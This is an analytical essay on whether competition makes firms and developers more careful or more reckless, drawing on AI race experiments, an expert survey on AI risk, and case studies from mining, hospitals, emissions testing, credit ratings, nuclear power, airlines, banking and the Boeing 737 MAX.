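Huber and colleagues recommend changing particular features of an experiment's design while keeping everything else the same. In the race game, the most useful change would be to remove the rival. One group would play alone, earning 1 unit for a Safe move and 2 for an Unsafe one. Each solo player would also receive 50 units at the end, regardless of speed, to match what an evenly matched player can expect from a prize of 100. The setback would have to threaten every player in both versions, so that losing no longer protected anyone from it. If the pairs then played Unsafe more often than the solo players, the likely reason would be the need to outpace someone.

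Experimenters could use the same game to test the conditions that matter most in the formal models. They could make each Unsafe move endanger both players' earnings, to see how far people ignore the risk they impose on each other. They could split the prize 60–40 instead of giving it all to the leader. They could also add players while holding the payoffs steady. A coin toss could give one player a head start, so that being behind no longer depended on earlier caution. Some pairs could vote on a common rule against Unsafe moves. Because results vary so much between designs, several teams should build their own version of each test.

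### What 272 experts expect

Researchers can't learn how likely a catastrophe is from games played for a few pounds, so some ask specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated the harm that 24 kinds of AI risk might do by 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

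Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 7% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. That drop was one of the largest for any of the risks. The definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, as well as more than a million deaths.

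Saeri and colleagues say that these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Their range of 12.0% to 21.6% around the 16.6% average shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't show how accurate the experts' estimates are.

The description that the experts read also stated that racing increases the risk that developers release unsafe systems, so they were judging how bad the effect would be, not whether it exists. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, and they may take those risks more seriously than other people do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices.

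The panel is also not fully independent of the other evidence. Han, who helped run both versions of the race game, is one of the paper's many authors, and some of the experts mentioned race pressures and the advantages of moving first when they explained their ratings. People who find the formal models convincing will probably give competition a high score, but those scores don't make the models more likely to be true.

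The fall from 16.6% to 7% might mean that the experts think this danger is easier to reduce than most, but Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high ratings have further to fall. They also kept the description of the precautions deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined better testing inside each company and another an international treaty.

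## Competition and the performance of firms

Economists know more about whether rivalry removes waste than about whether it causes catastrophes, because they have records from many industries that gained or lost competitors. One of the most thorough studies is of iron ore mining around the Great Lakes. The mines there supplied the region's steelmakers for nearly a century without foreign competition, then suddenly faced it in the early 1980s for reasons outside their control.

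### Iron ore from Brazil

The cost of shipping had protected the mines from Brazilian competition. In 1994, it cost $6.50 to ship a ton of ore from Brazil to Europe and $24.35 to ship it to Chicago, while a ton of pellets, a processed form of ore, sold for $38.03 in Europe (Schmitz 2005, *What Determines Productivity*). Brazilian producers would therefore have needed about $56 a ton in Chicago to earn as much as they did in Europe. Local mines could charge almost 50% more than the European price before Brazilian producers would earn more by selling in Chicago.

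Then steel production collapsed in the United States and Europe, and the European price of ore fell with it. In the late 1970s, Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20% more than local ones in Chicago. By the early 1980s they would have cost over 20% less, or 50% less according to a later paper by Schmitz. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and closed the rest for periods while they considered closing them permanently.

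The mines had a lot of inefficiency to remove. Union contracts barred machine operators from tightening a bolt or changing a fuse on their own machines, so operators had to call a repair worker. Repair workers were divided into nearly 30 job categories, and a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could easily have done. Meanwhile, trucks idled and furnaces at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit kept burning fuel. Repair staff made up about half the workforce at many mines.

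Faced with closure, many miners dropped these rules voluntarily, and new contracts removed others. Some mines cut their repair categories to a handful. At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, repair work fell from over half of all hours to about 28%. Total employment there halved, while output returned to its pre-crisis level.

Output per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines barely changed during the 1970s, but by 1987 it was 121% higher than in 1980. It also doubled in the American and Canadian industries as a whole, and Canadian mines got nearly 60% more ore from the same amount of materials. Schmitz checked whether anything other than the work rules could explain these gains.

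| Possible cause | What Schmitz found |
|---|---|
| The worst mines closed | Closures never accounted for more than 7% of the gain in Minnesota |
| Mines shrank to their best deposits | Most surviving mines produced as much in the late 1980s as in 1980 |
| Technology improved | There was no major advance, and investment was at record lows |
| Workers became more skilled | Labour adjusted for age and education fell by 43%, almost as much as hours worked (46%) |
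| Expensive labour led mines to use more machines | Wages rose more slowly relative to equipment prices than in the 1970s |
| Mines bought in more parts and repairs | These rose only from 9% to 14% of spending on materials |

The timing and pattern of the gains also suggest that changes in work rules contributed to them. Minntac changed its rules more than any other unionised mine in Minnesota and had the largest gain among them in the 1980s. Another mine closed and reopened in 1990 without a union. Within a few years its output per hour was four times its 1980 level, while no other mine had exceeded three times its own.

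Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, compared iron ore producers in different countries. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but hardly at all around the Pacific, so most Atlantic ore producers were in much more danger than Pacific ones. Productivity rose sharply in the threatened industries and changed little in Australia, a Pacific producer. The Minneapolis Fed's *Mining for Missing Links* explains that Brazil was an exception among Atlantic producers. Its costs were so low that its mines were under little pressure, and their productivity did not improve much either.

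This is strong evidence that competitive pressure can make existing organisations reform. It also counts against Robin Hanson's view that rivalry works mainly by replacing old organisations with new ones, since nearly all of the gain came from old mines that changed how they worked. But the pressure had to be severe. American steelmakers also had a terrible decade, but everyone expected some of them to survive. Their output per hour rose by 63%, compared with 103% for iron ore, even though steel technology was improving much faster. American railways faced more competition after deregulation in the 1980s but kept most of their restrictive rules.

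The Robe River mine in Australia reformed without a threat from foreign competition. In July 1986, its new owners abruptly abolished restrictive work practices. Output rose by about 75% in five years, and output per hour tripled. Determined owners can evidently bring about the same reforms as foreign competition, though no other Australian mine followed for years.

### Why the waste lasted

In their 2010 review, *Competition and Productivity*, Thomas Holmes and Schmitz separate the question of whether competition raises productivity from the question of how. The iron ore case makes the second question puzzling, because the old rules cost the mines so much that owners and workers could both have gained from dropping them. Schmitz doubts the explanation that workers simply liked idle time, since the rules left expensive machines idle too.

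Schmitz (2012), in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, argues that such work rules are a way to divide the profits of a sheltered industry. Reserving certain tasks for pipefitters guarantees them a share. American sugar producers, who had a legal cartel from 1934 to 1974, divided profits in much the same way, through quotas for factories and farmers. Nobody could sell a quota, so badly placed factories kept making sugar that better-placed ones could have made more cheaply. In cement, as in iron ore, foreign producers threatened to enter the market in the 1980s, work rules loosened, and output per worker doubled within a few years.

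Schmitz estimates that restrictive rules in iron ore and cement wasted over 20% of value added (the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials it buys). If similar industries, which made up about a quarter of the American economy in 1977, wasted as much, the loss would have been about 5% of national income. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger had calculated that monopoly cost less than 0.1% of national income, but he counted only the harm from monopolists producing too little, not the waste inside their factories. Schmitz calls the 5% figure extremely crude. It may well be too high, because the case studies cover industries where productivity rose sharply after protection ended, which probably had more waste than most.

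### How well firms are managed

That objection applies less to studies of many firms. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each of 18 practices, such as tracking performance and promoting people on merit. Interviewers asked open questions about what the firm actually did, which made it harder for managers to give flattering answers.

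Firms with at least five competitors had better management scores than firms with fewer. After adjusting for industry, country, size and many other factors, the difference was 0.14 on a standardised scale. That is about 0.15 points on the original five-point scale, roughly half the gap between the average American firm (3.32) and the average British one (3.04). Competition seemed to matter most for the worst-managed firms. About 7% of all firms scored 2 or less, which indicates only the most basic management, compared with 4.2% of firms with many competitors.

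Bloom and Van Reenen acknowledge that these are correlations. They think the true effect is probably larger than they suggest, because a well-managed firm tends to outgrow its rivals and then report having fewer of them. They could not establish how competition improves management. Managers in competitive industries did not work significantly longer hours, and the evidence that competition removes the worst firms was weak.

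Who ran the firm mattered more than how many rivals it had. Family firms that had passed control to the eldest son scored 0.32 lower on the standardised scale, a difference more than twice as large as the one for competition. Family-owned firms with outside managers scored no lower than firms with other owners. In later work, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found the same positive relationship between competition and management. They estimate that management accounts for about 30% of productivity differences between countries and a similar share of those between firms in the same country.

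### Too much competition for innovation

Once a firm has removed its waste, it can keep improving only by finding better products or methods. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argue in *Competition and innovation* that competition encourages innovation up to a point and discourages it beyond that, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Competition affects firms differently depending on how close they are to their rivals in technology. Suppose an industry has two firms. If one has better technology, it earns 10 and its rival earns 0. If their technology is equally good, each earns 4 when competition is mild and 1 when there is a price war.

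| | Gain from innovating, mild competition | Gain from innovating, fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level firm that takes the lead | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Laggard that catches up | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Fierce competition gives firms that are level with their rivals a stronger reason to innovate, because getting ahead lets them escape it, but it gives laggards a weaker reason, because catching up only gets them into a price war. When competition is mild, laggards catch up fairly often, so many industries contain level firms, and a little more competition makes those firms innovate more. When competition is already fierce, one of the level firms soon takes the lead and the laggards seldom catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a discouraged follower, so further competition reduces innovation.

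Aghion and colleagues tested this using the patents that British firms took out in the United States. They found the inverted U, and the data also supported two more specific predictions of their model. The technological gap between leaders and followers was wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were closer together in technology. An early version of the paper also found that firms under more pressure from debt may innovate more, especially when they have little competition. Like the change of owners at Robe River, this suggests that competition is only one source of pressure on firms to perform.

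Hashmi (2011), in *Competition and Innovation*, repeated the test with publicly traded American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship instead of the curve. Such tests often measure competition by how low profits are, which is a problem because a successful invention raises profits and makes the industry look less competitive even if nothing else has changed. Hashmi tried to get around this by using changes in exchange rates, which alter foreign competition for reasons unrelated to any firm's inventions. The British and American results could both be right if British firms were closer to one another technologically, since the model predicts that close rivals respond more to competition. That explanation is plausible but convenient, because it lets the same theory fit opposite findings.

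In a review of the later research, Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that competition usually increases innovation, particularly in markets that started with little competition. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rising part of the curve than for the falling part. An industry with a secure monopolist would probably innovate more if it had a rival, but it is much harder to say at what point additional rivals would reduce innovation.

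Frontier AI developers are close rivals, so the inverted-U model predicts that more competition would make them innovate faster. Formal models of AI races make much the same prediction, because a close rival gives each developer a reason to hurry. Aghion and colleagues treat the extra speed as a benefit because their model does not include harm from innovations to anyone outside the industry.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

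In the 1880s and 1890s, inventors built machines that could connect telephone calls automatically. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024), and did not replace its last operators until 1978. Operators once made up more than half of its workforce, so automation could have saved the company a lot of money. At first, the delay looks like that of a monopoly that had no need to innovate.

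The economist Michael Webb told this story in an 80,000 Hours interview about how quickly AI will replace workers. Webb stressed that AT&T was a monopoly that could do as it liked, but he did not blame the delay on a lack of rivals. Converting an exchange had a large fixed cost. A conversion replaced many operators in a city, while a rural exchange might employ only one, so AT&T left the smallest places until last.

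Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, agree that automatic exchanges were profitable only in larger markets, but they put more weight on how AT&T worked. Nearly everything else the company did had developed around its telephone operators. Replacing them meant changing those activities too, and automation began only after AT&T had adapted both its organisation and the machines.

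The two explanations fit different parts of the delay. The difficulty of reorganising the company might explain why AT&T waited until 1919 to automate the cities, where the savings were greatest, but small rural exchanges cannot. AT&T then moved fairly quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that it automated over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. The fixed cost is a good explanation for why the remaining exchanges took almost four more decades.

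Monopoly may still have contributed to AT&T's delay. Some independent telephone companies installed automatic exchanges well before AT&T did, as one would expect if firms without competitors change slowly. But the independents also had smaller and simpler systems to convert, so their example doesn't prove that monopoly slowed AT&T. A rival would have given AT&T a stronger reason to solve its organisational problems, but AT&T would still have faced them. Slow change in a monopoly is therefore weak evidence of decay unless a similar firm with competitors changed faster.

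### Harm that productivity figures miss

Studies of competition mostly measure output, costs, management and patents. A firm can improve on all of these while becoming more dangerous. Schmitz mentions that the iron ore mines cut back on preventive maintenance early in the crisis, which would have raised productivity for a few years and lowered it afterwards. The main gains lasted too long for this to explain them. But Schmitz does not report how many miners were injured, even though many of the figures for hours worked came from mine inspectors.

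Even accident figures would have revealed little about rare disasters. If the crisis had raised the yearly chance of a disaster at each of Minnesota's eight pellet mines by one in a thousand, there would still have been an 89% chance that the increase caused no disaster over fifteen years. In that case, anyone studying the mines would have recorded the gain in output and missed the added danger, even if a disaster would have cost far more than the mines had saved.

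A firm's efficiency sometimes benefits people outside it. The World Management Survey's *Original Papers* describes a study in which firms at the 75th percentile for management used 17.4% less energy for a given amount of output than firms at the 25th. Using less energy usually means less pollution, but firms pay for their energy, so a well-managed firm would save it even if nobody cared about pollution. The finding gives much less reason to expect firms to limit dangers that cost them nothing.

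Patents are an even poorer guide to social benefit, because a new weapon and a new vaccine count the same. In the industries where the evidence that competition helps is strongest, customers knew what they were buying. A steelmaker could test a shipment of pellets before paying for the next one, whereas patients and airline passengers can rarely judge the safety of a hospital or an airline.

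## Competition where customers cannot judge safety or quality

English hospitals are a useful test of competition where quality is hard to see, because governments made them compete under two sets of rules. In the 1990s, hospitals in the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) competed mainly on price for contracts with local health authorities, which had little information about quality. From 2006, patients could choose between hospitals for planned treatment. The government fixed the price of each procedure, and a public website soon provided information on each hospital's services and quality.

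### English hospitals under two sets of rules

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) measured hospital quality in the 1990s by the share of heart-attack patients who died. These patients rarely choose their hospital, so a hospital can't improve this figure by attracting healthier people. Death rates were higher where hospitals had more rivals within 30 minutes' drive. Ministers introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, then played it down and finally discouraged it. The gap in death rates followed these changes in policy and was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the higher death rates associated with competition outweighed the gains from better medical technology.

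The published version of *Competition and quality* reports, however, that waiting times were shorter where there was more competition. Health authorities could see how long patients waited but not how well a hospital treated heart attacks, so Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals cut the quality that nobody was measuring. They also allow that overall quality might have risen if hospitals improved the services for which patients could go elsewhere.

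When prices are fixed, a hospital can attract patients only by offering better care or a shorter wait. The 2006 reform should therefore have had more effect on hospitals with several rivals than on those with none. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals' death rates in 2003/4 and 2007/8, before and after the reform. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) used records of individual patients from 2002 to 2008. Both studies found that heart-attack deaths fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

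The British prime minister used the study by Cooper and colleagues to defend a controversial health bill. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) replied in the Lancet with *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*. In a press release from Queen Mary University of London, Pollock called the research "fundamentally flawed" and said it did not establish cause and effect. The researchers answered on an LSE blog that their critics had not explained how competition at fixed prices could harm quality and had no evidence that it did.

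Later work weakened the finding about heart attacks. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed patients until 2010 and accounted for which type of heart attack each had. They also allowed for age, other illnesses and similar factors affecting survival differently after 2006. With these changes, they estimated that the reform lowered the 7% death rate at an average hospital by 0.18 percentage points. The margin of error ran from a fall of 0.91 points to a rise of 0.56, so the reform may have had no effect on heart-attack deaths. It had no clear effect on stroke deaths either. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 points from an average of 3.5%, though this result was only just statistically significant.

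Emergency patients are also an odd group in which to look for the benefits of choice, because hospitals compete for patients who plan their treatment. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied three planned operations. At a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised emergency readmissions after hip replacements by 0.57 percentage points, from 5.72%, or about one extra readmission for every 175 patients. Readmissions after knee replacements rose by 0.30 points, from 1.9%, while heart bypass operations showed no effect. Waiting times for hip and knee patients also grew more where hospitals had more rivals.

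The likely reason is that the fixed price was too low. Suppose a hospital receives £5,000 for each hip replacement and spends £5,500. It then loses £500 on every patient attracted by its reputation for excellent hips, so it has a reason to let that reputation slip. Moscelli and colleagues' rough calculations suggest that hospitals lost more money on hips and knees than on bypasses. The critics of 2011 lacked this explanation, although it rests on estimates of cost. Hospitals also faced no financial penalty for these readmissions until 2011.

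### Testers who need to please the people they test

Drivers who take their cars for an exhaust test want to pass whether or not their car is clean, while the people who breathe the fumes want the garage to fail dirty cars. New York State licenses private garages to do these tests and fixes the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010, when the fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

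The test fee mattered less to a garage than the repair work a loyal customer brought in. Repairs and servicing for one popular car cost more than $2,200 a year, and the garage typically kept about half of that as margin. Drivers who failed the test were 11% less likely to return the following year, so a garage with rivals nearby had good reason to be lenient.

One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six competitors.

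Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the age, mileage and model of each car, since busy areas might have higher pass rates because of newer cars, for example. They then looked at garages that served only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These garages had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on their cars' test results. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

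In the most telling comparison, more competitors meant more passes for cars from 1996 to 2000 but made almost no difference for newer cars, which the rules made harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several indicators that recover only after a lot of driving. The test allowed two unrecovered indicators in the older cars and only one in the newer ones.

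Competition was probably a small part of the problem. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages dishonestly passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Each extra competitor adds only a further one in a hundred, but a garage without a close neighbour can still lose drivers to one across town.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors use the ratings for free, while the borrower pays for them. Agencies once charged investors, but that became difficult in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share.

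Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating market until a smaller agency, Fitch, grew from about 10% of corporate bond ratings in the mid-1990s to about a third a decade later. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly to study how the two older agencies responded. As Fitch's share rose, their ratings became more favourable. The ratings also became less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

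An earlier draft by Becker and Milbourn (2009), *Reputation and competition*, explains why a new rival could have this effect. An honest agency sometimes loses an unhappy client, but it accepts the loss to protect a reputation that will earn it money for years. If competition lowers those future earnings, the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Competition could also help, because an agency with a reputation for bad work loses clients only if they have somewhere else to go.

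*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), by Bae, Kang and Wang, disputes this finding. It argues that hidden differences between industries affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings. After adjusting for these differences, it finds no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had anticipated this objection. They checked that Fitch's growth did not follow an industry's profits or its demand for debt, and used Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict its later growth. The disagreement makes the ratings case weaker evidence than the garages, where Bennett and colleagues could compare competing garages with similar ones that did not have to please customers.

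Competition seems to have improved two services closely related to bond ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Hong and Kacperczyk that found less bias in stock analysts' forecasts when more analysts competed. This may be because the investors who use the forecasts pay for them indirectly, and most forecasts prove right or wrong within a year, while a bond may take twenty years to mature. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of the insurance market, where ratings became more informative after Standard & Poor's challenged A.M. Best's monopoly. That result is harder to explain, and it is a reason not to assume that competition is always harmful when there is a conflict of interest.

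### Nuclear plants and airlines

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had previously set prices that let utilities recover their costs. The new owners earned money only from the electricity they sold, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety.

The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in a 2014 article, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*. She compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed with their utilities, using records of fires, workers' exposure to radiation, enforcement action by the regulator, and unplanned events that can lead to an accident. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The plants also produced more electricity, mainly because they spent less time shut down.

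Preventing faults and fires also protected owners' profits here, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Government inspectors work permanently at each plant, and the operators also inspect one another. American law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers, so one owner's carelessness can cost the others money. But the law also caps what the industry must pay, which leaves the public with part of the risk of a very large accident.

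None of the reactors melted down, so the records, like those from the iron ore mines, can't show whether the chance of a rare disaster changed. Hausman's results are still reassuring, because serious accidents often begin with smaller faults.

American airlines are a longer-running example. Until 1978, the federal government controlled their fares and routes. Congress then let them compete but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of safety. Flying continued to become safer, although many people had expected airlines to save money on maintenance. But accident rates had already been falling before 1978, and aircraft, navigation and training were all improving, so the rates might have fallen faster without the new pressure on costs.

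A 1990 study by the economist Nancy Rose gives some support to that worry. It examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents. The pattern was strongest among smaller airlines. Competition that pushes a weak airline close to bankruptcy may therefore make that airline more dangerous, even while the industry as a whole gets safer. However, poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, in which case improving the airline's finances would not make it safer.

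An airline has strong reasons to avoid crashes, whatever its competitors do. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, kills its crew and frightens away customers, and investigators publish the cause. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about a crash within hours. These reasons are weaker for an owner who expects to go bankrupt before the next crash.

### What a bank has to lose

Banking economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risk. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that it does. When regulation protected banks from competitors, a bank's licence was valuable because its owners could expect years of good profits. They would lose those profits if the bank failed, so they had a reason to be careful. As new competitors entered the market, licences became less valuable and that reason weakened. Depositors did little to restrain risky banks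 because the government insured their money.

Suppose a bank's owners can take a gamble with a 50% chance of earning 50 and a 50% chance of ruining the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth 100, the expected gain is 25 and the expected loss is 50, so they refuse. If competition has reduced those profits to 10, the expected loss is only 5, so they accept. Keeley found that large American banks with more valuable market positions held more capital against losses, and that investors accepted lower interest on these banks' uninsured deposits because they considered the banks safer.

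John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that Keeley's argument left out the borrowers. In their model, banks with few rivals charge high interest, which leads borrowers to take bigger risks to make their projects worthwhile. A shop owner who borrows at 6% can profit from a safe expansion that returns 8%, but at 12% the owner would need a riskier venture with a higher return. More competition lowers interest rates, makes borrowers more cautious and could therefore make banks safer.

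David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 how both effects can operate together. When competition lowers loan rates, fewer borrowers default, but the bank also earns less from those who repay, which leaves it less income to cover its losses. In their model, the first few competitors can make a bank safer, but many competitors make it more likely to fail. Economists have found evidence for both effects in different countries and periods, partly because they measure competition and risk in different ways.

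The dispute is unresolved, but in both Keeley's account of banks and Becker and Milbourn's account of rating agencies, firms behave well because they expect valuable future profits that they could lose. Severe competition made the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes cut waste by bringing them close to closure. In an industry where firms are cautious because they have something to lose, the same pressure could make them reckless.

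### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In each case the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Boeing developed the aircraft in response to Airbus, which announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, was soon preparing to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new design, but in 2011 it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and engineers added MCAS to compensate.

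In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the US House Transportation Committee published the most detailed official account of the decisions that followed. It describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus. Airlines wanted pilots to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. That gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new in the aircraft. Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

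Rivalry can explain why Boeing hurried and wanted to avoid new training, but it doesn't explain why the FAA approved the design. American law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not understood the system well enough to assess it independently. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. House investigators found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. They also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, which looks like regulatory capture.

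The FAA had another chance to act after the first crash. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. No competitor was pressing the FAA to keep the MAX in service, although grounding it would have hurt Boeing against Airbus.

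Indonesian investigators also found causes that had little to do with Airbus or the FAA. A repair company had set the faulty sensor incorrectly, the airline had not dealt properly with problems on earlier flights, and the crew struggled to manage the emergency. Even so, a single faulty part should not have been able to bring the aircraft down, and Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time.

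The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, and American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. The prospect of such a loss should have made Boeing careful, but the people making the decisions apparently did not think a disaster was likely, since they assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds. A firm's fear of its own accidents protects the public only against accidents the firm takes seriously. Customers had little power to correct the mistake beforehand, because they did not know how MCAS worked and the only other large supplier, Airbus, had a waiting list of several years.

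### What separates the cases

Competition did less harm where failures were visible early and expensive for the firm responsible.

| Case | How soon outsiders could see poor quality | Who bore most of the cost | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Waits at once, death rates seldom | Patients | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Sooner, through published information | Patients | Mixed, and worse for hips and knees |
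| Exhaust tests | Almost never | People who breathe the air | More dishonest passes |
| Credit ratings | Often only after years | Investors | Less accurate ratings, though disputed |
| Nuclear plants | Soon for faults and shutdowns | Owners for small faults, the public too for large accidents | Safety held or improved |
| Airlines | Within hours of a crash | Airlines and passengers | Safety improved overall, with concerns about weak airlines |

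Published measures of quality help, but they are not enough. A hospital that loses money on every hip patient has no reason to attract more of them with good results. Measures can also draw effort away from what isn't measured, as measuring hospital waiting times seems to have done in the 1990s.

How well inspection works depends on how hard the test is to cheat, and more visits may not make up for a test that is easy to cheat. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover, and visited every garage at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet competition was still associated with more dishonest passes. The stricter limit on reset indicators seems to have done more to prevent cheating. Newer cars also have fewer faults to hide, so the comparison is imperfect, but pass rates dropped sharply for exactly the model year in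 which the stricter limit began. Inspection at Boeing was weak because inspectors depended on the manufacturer to tell them what to inspect.

Liability can turn harm to other people into a cost for the firm, but only up to what the firm can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a shortcut that adds a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The shortcut costs the public about $1 billion on average, but the company's owners lose only $10 million on average because they can lose no more than the company. They will take the shortcut if it saves $20 million. Insurance can narrow this gap if an insurer covers the full damage and charges more for risky behaviour, though few insurers could pay for a loss that large.

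An airline bears a substantial share of the damage when it loses an aircraft, but a firm that causes a far larger disaster does not. The encouraging results for nuclear plants and airlines come from industries with frequent small failures, strict inspectors and owners who lose money whenever something breaks. They are much weaker grounds for confidence about a technology whose worst accident might come with little warning and mostly harm outsiders.

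## Rivalry between states and the building of capable governments

A badly run state may lose its land to a neighbour, much as a badly run airline may go bankrupt. European states often lost land this way, and many historians think the danger forced rulers to build governments that could raise taxes, borrow money and enforce laws.

### War and the tax collector

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared early European governments to protection rackets. Kings taxed their subjects for defence in wars the kings had helped to start, much as a racketeer sells a shopkeeper protection from his own threats. Few of them meant to build a modern state. A lord who wanted to beat his rivals needed soldiers, and to pay them he needed tax collectors and lenders. He also had to disarm local nobles who might resist him. The tax offices, courts and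 police forces he set up in the process outlasted the war.

In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to continue his war. By 1715 the French crown owed about 3 billion francs, or 18 years of royal revenue. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Taxes seldom fell back to their prewar level, so governments tended to grow with each war.

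A government that collects more tax doesn't necessarily serve its people better. In Tilly's account, governments served their people better when ordinary people resisted and rulers had to bargain with them, conceding rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. Rulers who get their weapons from abroad have less need to bargain, and their armies can come to dominate the country. Tilly saw this happening in many client states of the United States and the Soviet Union. He admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name".

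### Many states or one empire

Other historians think Europe gained more from having many governments than from war itself. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that rivalry limited the damage one bad ruler could do, because merchants could take their money elsewhere. Joel Mokyr applies the same argument to ideas. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, fled to Rotterdam and published there what he could not have published at home. Scholars also read one another's work across borders, so Europe's division into many small states gave them this freedom without limiting their audience to one country.

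Philip Hoffman gives a more military explanation in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He describes European rulers as competing in a long tournament for territory and glory, in which they kept improving their guns and ships. Chinese emperors fought mainly steppe horsemen, against whom early guns were less useful. Walter Scheidel goes furthest, arguing in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern growth was possible because no empire after Rome ruled most of Europe.

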